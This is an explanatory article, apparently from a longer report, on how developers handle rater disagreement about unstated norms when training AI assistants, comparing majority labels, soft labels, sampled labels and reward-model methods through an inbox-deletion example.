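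| Rule, shortened | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

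The best strategy reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third. But no strategy was best for every rule, and some made no difference or slightly increased disagreement, so a developer would have to test them on each rule.

The second experiment changed the rules themselves. One judge model applied all twelve strategies, which gave twelve readings of each rule, and a smaller model rewrote the five rules on which the readings differed most. In one version, the researchers trained the rewriting model with this reward:

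reward = 0.8 × agreement among the readings + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording

For the best rewrites, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on the same 5,000 conversations. These numbers aren't comparable with those in the table, because a single model supplied all the readings.

### Agreement is not correctness

Judges can agree on a rewritten rule because its meaning has changed. In another version of the experiment, the researchers prompted the model for rewrites without rewarding similarity to the original. The model turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily check for a song, but it has little to do with the original rule. Seven people rated how well each rewrite preserved the meaning, from −1 (significant change) to 1 (little change), and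 gave this one an average of −0.86.

Smaller changes are harder to notice. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, but the rewrite only prohibited promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe clearly passes the new rule but arguably fails the old one. Entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03, and most of the seven thought the rewrite had kept the meaning. He and colleagues accept that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended, and they recommend human review.

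Human panels can make the same mistake. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers, aiming for high agreement, devised a detailed scheme for classifying television violence. They achieved high agreement, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The objection is therefore sound, and it is especially serious for unstated norms. Suppose the developer writes the guideline "the assistant must always ask before permanent deletion". All ten raters will agree that the assistant broke it. But the user never saw this guideline, and six of the raters still think the request did not imply that the assistant should ask first. Developers can legitimately rewrite a guideline to make the question clearer, but here the developer has given the raters the answer.

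### Asking the same rater again

Some labels reflect only tiredness or a slip of the hand. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate this kind of noise from the other influences on a label:

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

Y_ijt is the label that rater i gives case j on occasion t. μ_j is the shared interpretation of the case, and δ_ij is the rater's stable departure from it. β_j represents how ambiguous the case is, ρ_i represents the rater's habits across all cases, such as general strictness, and σ_ijt represents passing noise. Only the noise depends on the occasion, so a developer can estimate it by asking the rater the same question again some weeks later.

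A rater who slips independently with probability e on each judgment will give the same answer to a case twice with probability (1 − e)² + e². A rater who slips 10% of the time will be consistent 82% of the time, and one who slips 30% of the time only 58%. If all ten raters really see no norm in a case, four or more will still report one about 1.3% of the time with 10% slips, but about 35% of the time with 30% slips. A 6 to 4 split is therefore much stronger evidence of real disagreement when the raters are consistent. Even so, at the 10% slip rate, four or more raters would report a norm in about 130 of every 10,000 uncontested cases.

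Raters can disagree with their own earlier labels. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), a study of visibility in photographs, the reference rater relabelled 232 images after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. But 89% of the images that received a visibility rating both times stayed in the same broad group, "good" or "poor". If this carries over to conduct, raters will be more consistent about whether a norm applied than about its strength on a ten-point scale.

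The widest disagreements may be the least stable. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated only moderately with their own earlier ones but agreed much better with each other. The scores changed most on texts where the raters had originally been furthest apart. Some of this change is expected, because extreme differences tend to contain more noise.

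A rater who changes sides on the newsletters may be torn rather than careless. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), which examines one expert's repeated labels of the same text, argues that changing labels can mark places where more than one reading is legitimate. Being torn seems less common than disagreement between people who have each made up their minds. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters could choose several labels for how one sentence relates to another, but 83% of responses contained only one.

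Chew and colleagues analysed a similar dataset, in which four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained their choices. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, under blinded conditions. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between sentence pairs than between raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in their statistical model). When they counted only labels that a rater later rejected as their own mistake, errors varied more between raters (1.19) than between pairs (0.05). These estimates are rough because there were only four raters, but the definition of an error clearly affects whether errors seem to come mainly from the sentence pairs or from the raters.

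The same design can show whether raters form stable groups. If nearly everyone rejects the explanations given for certain cases, those cases are probably just confusing. If the four raters who saw a norm keep accepting one another's explanations and rejecting those of the other six, they are probably applying a different standard.

However, asking raters the same question again can't show whether a consistent answer reflects their values or a misunderstanding. For example, the DICES raters who judged the whole conversation instead of the response would probably do so again.

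### Predicting an answer from the rater's other answers

Asking every rater about every case twice is expensive. A cheaper method starts with a table of labels, with a row for each rater and a column for each case. Software looks for patterns in the table and predicts what each rater would normally say about each case. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes a version that treats the prediction as the rater's real opinion and the recorded label as a noisy copy of it. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) credits Gordon and colleagues with the related proposal to judge AI classifiers against each rater's stable opinion.

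Suppose one of the six raters who accepted the newsletter deletion had objected to nearly every other permanent deletion in the batch. The software would predict an objection here too, so the recorded answer might be a slip. But the rater might also make a deliberate exception for newsletters, and the table can't show which. The prediction therefore justifies asking the rater again, but not overwriting the answer. With enough labels from one person, a developer can also learn which kinds of deletion that person accepts.

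Other methods look for patterns across groups. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates how competent each rater is and whether whole groups consistently label differently. The model can then discount spam without treating a group's shared view as a mistake. However, it may still underestimate the competence of a careful rater whose view is unusual within their group.

### Sorting a batch of split cases

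The developer should start with the easiest checks and rule out misreadings before looking for stable views, because a rater who misreads an item the same way each time can appear to hold a stable view.

1. **Compare how often each rater sees a norm.** In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.39 when a new rater joined. That rater had flagged 66.7% of items, against 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. An unusual rate is a reason to talk to the rater, who may have misunderstood the task or may simply be stricter.
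2. **Check the comprehension questions.** Collect new answers to replace those of raters who failed, whichever side they took.
3. **Ask what raters assumed.** If they imagined different facts, add whatever the assistant could have known and put the question again.
4. **Test the guideline on a small sample.** Kraus and Kroll suggest asking whether clarification would resolve the disagreement or whether the task really depends on personal judgement. If a rewrite helps, someone other than its author should check that it still asks the same question.
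5. **Question some raters again after several weeks.** Include a random sample to estimate the noise, and add answers that differ from what the rater's other labels predict.
6. **Compare the remaining raters' rules and groups.** Keep each person's answer, including those that fit no group.
7. **Mark the rest as "cause unknown".** Xu and colleagues note that separating error from legitimate variation remains difficult, even with raters' explanations. The developer should store the individual answers for these cases too, since it is easy to merge them later but impossible to recover them from a single label.

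## Training on the majority label

After fixing misread cases and unclear guidelines, a developer still has to turn the remaining answers into training data. The simplest method is a vote, which keeps the most common answer to each case and drops the others. Panels with an even number of raters also need a rule for ties, such as picking a side at random. If a population splits 60 to 40, ten raters chosen at random will tie about 20% of the time.

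The inbox case becomes a single training example with the label "no norm". Suppose the model currently gives this label a probability q. A standard measure of its error is

loss = −ln q

If q is the probability the model gives to the majority label, the loss is 0.51 when q is 0.6 and 0.01 when q is 0.99. The loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a case on which four of ten raters dissented, just as it would if all ten had agreed.

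### When a vote beats a single rater

Majority voting is easiest to justify when every case has one true answer and raters judge independently and are right more often than not. Their mistakes then partly cancel out. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the first proof of this kind, known as a jury theorem, in 1785, as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems*.

Suppose a norm really does apply to some case, and each of five raters has a probability of 0.6 of seeing it. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

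P = (10 × 0.6³ × 0.4²) + (5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four raters out of five. A single rater would be right 60% of the time, and the panel of five is right 68% of the time. A panel of 25 would be right about 85% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the two assumptions about raters, that they err independently and that each is right more often than wrong, are hard to satisfy together. In one example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security video. Jurors may be right more often than wrong across all trials, but their verdicts aren't independent, because evidence like this misleads all of them at once. If we consider only this trial, the jurors' remaining mistakes may be independent, but each juror will probably be wrong.

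Descriptions of an AI assistant's conduct can mislead raters in the same way. Suppose raters judge correctly 70% of the time on the three-quarters of descriptions that are clear, but only 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. A single rater is still right 60% of the time on average, and the majority of a panel of five is right about 67% of the time. But no panel of any size can do better than 75%, because adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely on the misleading descriptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups do better under plausible assumptions but don't become infallible. A developer with misleading descriptions may therefore gain more from rewriting them than from hiring more raters.

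A simple majority is also not the best rule if some raters are more skilled than others. When raters judge independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule weights each rater by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater is right. One rater who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each rater's reliability and makes smaller changes to the model where the reliable raters disagree. The method still assumes a true preference behind the answers.

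### The same numbers without a true answer

Now suppose that there is no true answer, and that 60% of the population see no norm while 40% see one. By the same arithmetic, the "majority label" from five randomly chosen raters will match the more common view 68% of the time and the minority view 32% of the time. In the jury calculation, that 32% was the rate of wrong answers, but here no rater has made a mistake.

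Across 1,000 similar cases, each with its own panel of five, the developer would collect about 683 "no norm" labels and 317 "norm" labels. A model trained on them could learn to give "norm" a probability of 0.32, which reflects some of the disagreement but understates the 40% who see a norm. With panels of 25 the probability would be 0.15, and with panels of 101 it would be 0.02. As panels get larger, the labels match the majority view more often but retain less information about how many people disagree.

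Whether this matters depends on why the developer asked the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the first, raters extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to review. They try to answer as the developer would, so disagreement is noise and a single label is usually appropriate. In the second, raters provide evidence. The jury argument can justify a single label for a factual question, but for a community's standards Coyne prefers the share of raters behind each answer, because the aim is to estimate how opinion is divided. In the third, a representative panel has authority to decide how the system behaves. Majority rule is then the usual starting point, though Coyne thinks it needs a further argument about fairness.

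The inbox panel could fill any of these roles. A vote is reasonable if the raters are applying the developer's policy on deletion, but it discards most of the answer if the developer wants to know what users expect.

The developer can also restore the jury argument by asking raters to predict what most people think, because that question has a true answer. Condorcet's jury theorem then applies if raters' predictions are independent and usually right. False consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views, makes the second condition less likely to hold, particularly for raters in a minority.

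### The case for the majority

A norm that almost nobody recognises is arguably not a social norm. By the standard Bicchieri develops in *The Rules We Live By*, a lone rater who insists that everyone asks before deleting newsletters has misjudged the group, even if the objection is sincere. The majority label would correctly leave that objection out.

The argument supports some threshold, but not necessarily a majority. If four people in ten share an expectation and know that many others share it, they may have a norm of their own. Bicchieri also points out that people often apply norms automatically, by comparing a new situation with familiar ones. One rater may liken clearing an inbox to tidying a desk and another to shredding files, so they apply different norms.

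Large disagreements with the majority may also be mistakes. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) proposes a method for adapting models to minority cultures that gives less weight to the minority preferences that diverge most from a model of everyone's preferences. The paper's rationale is that as the divergence grows, rater error becomes a more likely explanation than culture. This is sensible protection against noise, but it would also reduce the influence of a minority's most distinctive views.

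The practical advantages are easier to defend. A user can learn what to expect from an assistant that treats newsletters the same way every time, and an auditor can check its conduct against a list of single answers. But these advantages require large panels or a separate check for consistency, because with five raters per case, nearly identical cases can easily receive opposite labels.

### What a head count leaves out

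A vote gives the same weight to a rater who would barely notice a loss and one who would suffer badly from it. Suppose the six raters who saw no norm would find a question from the assistant slightly annoying, while the other four rely on old newsletters for their work. The majority label would spare six people a slight annoyance but seriously harm four. Following the majority minimises the expected harm only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

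The people most at risk may also be a small part of the panel. Someone with a legal duty to keep correspondence could be harmed more by permanent deletion than most raters, but has only one vote. Oesterling and colleagues compared the safety rules they had inferred for each demographic group with rules fitted to majority labels. The groups whose rules differed least were the largest in their categories, such as women and white raters. The majority labels already reflected much of what these groups thought, so the vote risked discarding more of what smaller groups thought.

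These losses can add up for the same person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user who is in the minority on formality, detail and communication style, and so gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. If every norm split people 60 to 40 and their opinions on different norms were unrelated, about 22% of users would agree with the majority on all three norms. With ten norms, fewer than 1% would agree with it on all ten.

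In that situation almost everyone would lose some votes and win others. Coyne notes that people who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they have other chances to be in the majority. But if opinions on deletion, spending and privacy are correlated, the same cautious users will lose nearly every time, and this defence of majority rule no longer applies to them.

Even a norm that most people report can be a poor training target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites norms that discriminate against women and minorities. It also describes pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others think. In one study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A vote on what "most people" accept could therefore produce a norm that few of the voters support.

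A majority label doesn't record whether raters disagreed, so someone who later inspects the training data can't tell which cases deserve another look. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that how developers combine raters' answers determines which valid interpretations a model can learn from.

### Reward models and divided raters

For years, researchers could hardly study this loss because public datasets of preferences between AI responses had either one rater per example or only a merged label. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with the creators of two datasets to release each rater's answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and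 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers examined samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one disagreement can have several causes.

| Type | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
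| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

"Clear out my inbox" would belong in the first row because it has more than one valid reading. The style categories also involve unstated expectations. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, without saying how long the answer should be, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. However, a long answer does less damage than an unwanted deletion.

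Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama 3, an openly available language model, some on majority labels and others on each rater's separate answer. On new MultiPref cases, a model trained on majority labels gave its higher-scoring response an average winning probability of 0.79 when raters agreed and 0.80 when they were divided. Training on every answer lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.66, so the model was less confident overall but still didn't distinguish the divided cases from the others.

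A further test measured how often reward models could tell which of two cases divided raters when raters agreed on the other. Standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 6-to-4 split among raters should produce a smaller gap in scores than a 9-to-1 split. But on a new case, the model has to recognise from the text alone that people will disagree, and these models couldn't. The researchers' own models, designed to predict a range of scores, did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, but were still far from reliable.

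Evaluation can favour one side too. When the researchers used a language model as a judge, it picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref cases where raters disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. In a separate test on ambiguous requests, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked for clarification. A developer who tested the inbox assistant this way might penalise it for asking before it deleted anything. These judges were models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

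Later work found that disagreement can be lost before anyone votes, when the responses on offer are too similar for raters to express their differences. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. If both versions of the inbox assistant delete the newsletters without asking, even a complete record of the votes won't reveal that four raters wanted the assistant to ask first.

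### Votes near a boundary

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where a majority vote discards the most disagreement. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. For 405 (42.6%) of the 950 test posts on which they disagreed, all the raters considered the post harmful but split over whether it was hateful or only offensive.

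Raters had also highlighted the words that explained their choice. On these boundary posts, 58% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels had highlighted mostly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same things but set different thresholds for the labels, although three raters per post aren't enough to rule out slips. Raters of the inbox case could all point to the word "permanently" and still disagree about whether the assistant should have asked.

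The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of the posts where raters agreed, but on only 58% of those where they disagreed. When it was wrong on a disputed post, its average confidence was 71%. Soft labels didn't significantly improve its accuracy on the disputed posts.

The drop from 80% to 58% probably exaggerates the model's failure, because the majority of three raters is a shaky standard. Suppose the population divides 60 to 40 on a post, and three raters split 2 to 1. The probability that the two raters hold the more common view is

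(3 × 0.6² × 0.4) / (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.6

A model that always gave the population's majority view would therefore match the label on only 60% of such posts. This figure is only an illustration, since real posts divide people to different degrees, but it is close to the 58% that Muhumuza and colleagues measured. The high confidence is more worrying, because an assistant designed to ask the user whenever it was unsure would often fail to ask in disputed cases.

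### Five ways of handling disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares majority labels with other training targets. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five AI responses to gender-related prompts. They rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, using a five-point scale, which produced 27,375 ratings. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who gave different ratings in 85% of cases, though this includes differences as small as "agree" and "strongly agree".

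The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven openly available models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions without the usual safety restrictions. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. In a check on 50 responses, its scores matched the judgments of two human experts 85% of the time.

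| Handling of disagreement | Labels available (estimate) | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses useful information in the disagreement. But the training sets almost certainly differed in size. The paper doesn't give their sizes, so those in the table are estimates based on the paper's other figures. Keeping every rating provided about three times as many labels as majority voting, while using only unanimous cases provided about a seventh as many. Lack of data alone might explain why training on unanimous cases achieved so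 little.

Averaging is the most informative comparison. It also leaves one label per response, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the size of the dataset probably isn't the whole explanation. A dissenting rater can shift an average. If three raters give 2, 2 and 5, the most common rating is 2 but the average is 3. However, an average hides how much the ratings vary, so a model can do well on this test without learning which cases divide people.

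The experiment may also have put majority voting at a disadvantage. With about three raters and five possible answers, all three could easily choose different answers, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why the majority label did little better than one rater chosen at random. A panel of five answering a yes-or-no question about a norm would always have a majority.

The number of points on the scale also made a difference. The researchers converted the same answers to coarser scales and trained the models again, keeping every rating except the neutral ones in the two-point version, which again meant less data. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the reduction was about 22% larger with five points than with two. A developer asking about norms should therefore be reluctant to throw away "can't say" answers.

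The raters' gender also affected the result. Models trained on women's ratings gave responses that were 0.035 less toxic than those of models trained on men's. The training algorithm had a larger effect than either factor. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a common alternative, reduced it by only 0.020.

GPT-4o-mini scored the responses for toxicity without comparing them with what the participants had accepted or rejected, so none of these scores measures how faithfully a model reflects its raters. A model could score better by avoiding language that most participants thought was fine.

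Less toxicity is nearly always an improvement, but with an unstated norm, an assistant can go wrong either by deleting too much or by asking too often. If researchers counted only unwanted deletions, an assistant that never deleted anything would get a perfect score, even though it would fail the six raters who were happy for it to go ahead. A fair comparison of training targets for norms would have to count overreach and overcaution separately.

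## Training on the distribution of judgements

To keep the four objections in the inbox case, a developer can train the model on the soft label, 0.4 for "norm" and 0.6 for "no norm". Let q be the probability that the model gives to "norm". The standard measure of error, cross-entropy, weights the penalty for each answer by the share of raters who gave it:

loss = −0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q)

With soft labels, a model that is 99% sure there was no norm has a loss of 1.85 on this case. With the majority label, the same confidence gives a loss of 0.01. The soft-label loss is smallest, at 0.67, when q is 0.4.

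The reason lies in the slope of the loss. The model computes q from a raw score z, using q = 1 / (1 + e^−z). As z changes, each "norm" answer contributes q − 1 to the slope and each "no norm" answer contributes q. Weighting these by the raters' shares gives

slope = 0.4(q − 1) + 0.6q = q − 0.4

Training lowers z when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative, so q moves towards 0.4 from either side and stops there. The same formula, predicted probability minus rater share, works for any number of answers, so "can't say" can be a separate answer with its own share.

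No model can get the loss on this case below 0.67, because the raters split 6 to 4. A developer should subtract each case's minimum loss before comparing cases, since 0.67 is the best possible loss for a 6 to 4 split but a poor one for a unanimous case.

Soft labels also preserve the overall level of disagreement when panels are small. Majority labels from panels of five turned 40% into 32%, but soft labels from the same panels still average 40%, because every answer counts toward the average. A single panel can be far off, since about 8% of such panels would contain nobody who sees the norm.

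### Training on one answer at a time

A developer can train toward the same target without using fractional labels. Training usually makes many passes through the data, called epochs. At the start of each epoch, the developer can draw one answer for the inbox case at random, with a 40% chance of "norm" and a 60% chance of "no norm", and train on it as if it were the only answer. The slope is q − 1 in about 40% of epochs and q in the rest, which averages q − 0.4, the same as with the soft label. Individual steps are noisier than with soft labels, especially when raters are evenly divided. The two methods are identical when raters are unanimous.

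The other method is to cycle through the recorded votes. The developer shuffles the ten answers once and uses the next one in each epoch. After ten epochs, the model has trained on every rater's answer exactly once. This method requires the individual answers or their counts, whereas random sampling requires only the shares.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared these methods in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) using CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people have sorted into ten categories. They trained an image classifier on 80% of the photographs, then measured its cross-entropy on the rest against the share of raters who chose each category. The table gives averages over ten runs.

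| Labels used in training | Error against raters' shares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% |
| Soft label | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| One answer sampled each epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% |

Soft and sampled labels both clearly beat majority labels, and the difference between them is too small to matter. Nearly all of the gain is in the model's predicted probabilities, and accuracy hardly changes. This may be why Muhumuza and colleagues, who measured accuracy, found no significant benefit from soft labels on disputed hate-speech posts.

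Two further tests show that the method depends on matching each photograph with its own rater shares and on resampling answers during training. When the researchers gave each photograph the rater shares of a different one, accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance, although the overall amount of disagreement in the data was unchanged. When they kept each sampled answer for 50 epochs instead of drawing a new one every time, the error rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A developer who picks one rater's answer per case and never changes it would therefore lose most of the benefit.

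The researchers also simulated smaller panels. With five votes per photograph, the error was 0.586 for soft labels, 0.560 for sampling and 0.565 for cycling. With ten votes, cycling had the lowest error, at 0.537, compared with 0.579 for soft labels. The gains over soft labels were larger where the small panel's shares differed more from the full panel's, which suggests that training on single answers makes a model less likely to fit chance variation in a small sample. However, each figure averages only five runs, and none of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

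### From pictures to language

All of this evidence comes from photographs, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh leave language for future work. There may be no right answer when raters disagree about a norm, whereas there usually is one when people disagree about a blurry picture of an animal.

A second study, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), used even simpler images. It asked 480 people to label digits, some handwritten and some made by software that blended two digits together. For each image, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Collecting several labels per image can correct a wrong label, and it can also show the model how far people disagree. Earlier work had mixed up these two benefits, and the study's main contribution is to separate them.

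On blended digits that people disagreed about, replacing the original labels with new majority labels raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Soft labels added another 4.4 to 6.3 points. They also brought the models' probabilities much closer to the share of raters who chose each label. For the strongest of the three models, the average gap (measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match) fell from 0.91 to 0.48. The gap hardly changed on images where everyone agreed. About six labels per image were enough.

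The blended digits also came with probabilities generated by a model. A classifier trained on those probabilities had a gap of 1.61 on the disputed images, worse than one trained on people's majority labels. This is a reason not to use a language model to generate soft labels for a norm, though Pavlovic and colleagues tested only one way of generating them. They also warn against assuming their results hold for language.

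The closest evidence on language comes from *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026), which trained a small language model, Llama-3.2 1B, with the same cross-entropy loss. One dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans. On one question, 53.8% of respondents called education spending a top priority and 34.0% called it important but not a top priority. Jo measured how much of the model's probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the respondents' answers. On questions the model hadn't seen, training reduced this distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Making the original model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced it only to 0.17.

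Training on one topic usually helped with others, and helped most when the topics were related, such as politics and trust in institutions. If norms work the same way, training on judgements about deleting email might help a model predict judgements about deleting files more than it helps with judgements about spending money. None of the studies described here tested this.

The second dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." These answers are open-ended, and the gains were smaller. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, training lowered the average distance on new questions by about 0.07, to 0.67. For a fifth of the new questions, the model still produced none of the answers people had given.

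Both kinds of training had side effects. After OpinionQA, the model answered fewer general-knowledge questions correctly in almost all the subjects that Jo shows. After *Family Feud*, it did better on those questions but cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines ("Why did the scarecrow win an award?"). Jo suspects that it had learned to stop after a few words. If so, the short training answers were responsible, and majority labels in the same format might have done the same damage, but the study didn't test this. Either way, a developer who teaches an assistant to predict rater shares should check that it can still do its other work, or use a separate model for the predictions.

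Matching shares on average is also easier than knowing which cases divide people, as Zhang and colleagues' reward models showed.

### How a faithful reward model can produce majority conduct

Suppose the developer solves that problem too, and has a reward model that reproduces the inbox split exactly. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives deletion the same lead over asking as before:

gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

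With the usual penalty for moving away from its starting model, the assistant then maximises

average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β is the weight of the penalty. With two possible actions, setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

P(delete) / P(ask) = P₀(delete) / P₀(ask) × e^(gap/β)

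where P₀ is the starting model's probability. Since the gap is ln 1.5, the last factor is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If the starting model is equally likely to delete or ask, a penalty weight of 1 leaves odds of 1.5 to 1, so the assistant deletes 60% of the time. A weight of 0.1 gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the assistant deletes 98% of the time. The table adds two starting models that already lean one way.

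| Penalty weight β | Starts at 10% deletion | Starts at 50% deletion | Starts at 90% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 98% | 99.8% |

Only one cell matches the raters' judgements. A weak penalty makes the assistant act as though nearly every rater had approved of deletion, while a strong one mostly preserves its earlier behaviour, which no rater chose.

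Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme version of this "preference collapse" and point out that even a perfect reward model doesn't prevent it. They also found that an even starting point is rare. In most pairs of random responses from Llama-2-7B, the model gave one response a far higher probability than the other. They suspect length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word pieces, which tends to make longer texts much less probable.

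To fix this, they replace the penalty with a reward for variety, so the assistant maximises the average of score − ln P(response). The best solution then gives each response a probability proportional to e^score, which reproduces the 60 to 40 split from any starting point. In practice they had to apply this only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model, or the assistant might have produced nonsense. On Llama-2-7B, the remaining mismatch with the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57. The responses also became more than twice as long, and their text somewhat less predictable.

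*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also reports that training only for expected reward concentrates a model on a few high-scoring responses, even when many others score about as well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have documented this in several fields. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* traces part of the problem to the training objective. When the KL penalty is weak, the best solution to that objective favours only a few responses, so better optimisation won't help.

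### Predicting a split and acting it out

Restoring the 60 to 40 split is useful when a model writes stories or suggests names, because variety costs the user little. It makes much less sense for the inbox. Suppose that 60% of users are content for the assistant to delete old newsletters and 40% want it to ask. An assistant that always deletes does what the user wants 60% of the time. If it instead deletes at random in 60% of runs, it does what the user wants in only

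0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of them, because its choice has nothing to do with which user it is serving. Over ten requests, a user who objects to deletion would be almost certain to lose some mail (99.99%), and a user who is happy with it would be almost certain to face an unnecessary question (99.4%). The assistant would match the population and still let down nearly everyone in it.

The distribution is more useful as a prediction, with a fixed rule for acting on it. The soft-label loss is well suited to training the predictor. The KL calculation matters because developers who combine the same information into a single reward score may lose it by the end of training.

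### Several reward models instead of one

Another way to preserve the split is to train several reward models, each with a consistent point of view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting the models so that the combined weight of those that score a response higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the inbox case, models with a combined weight of 0.6 should score deletion higher, and those with the remaining 0.4 should score asking higher. The paper calls a set of models "pairwise calibrated" if this match holds for all pairs of responses, and measures the error as the average squared difference between the weights and the raters' shares.

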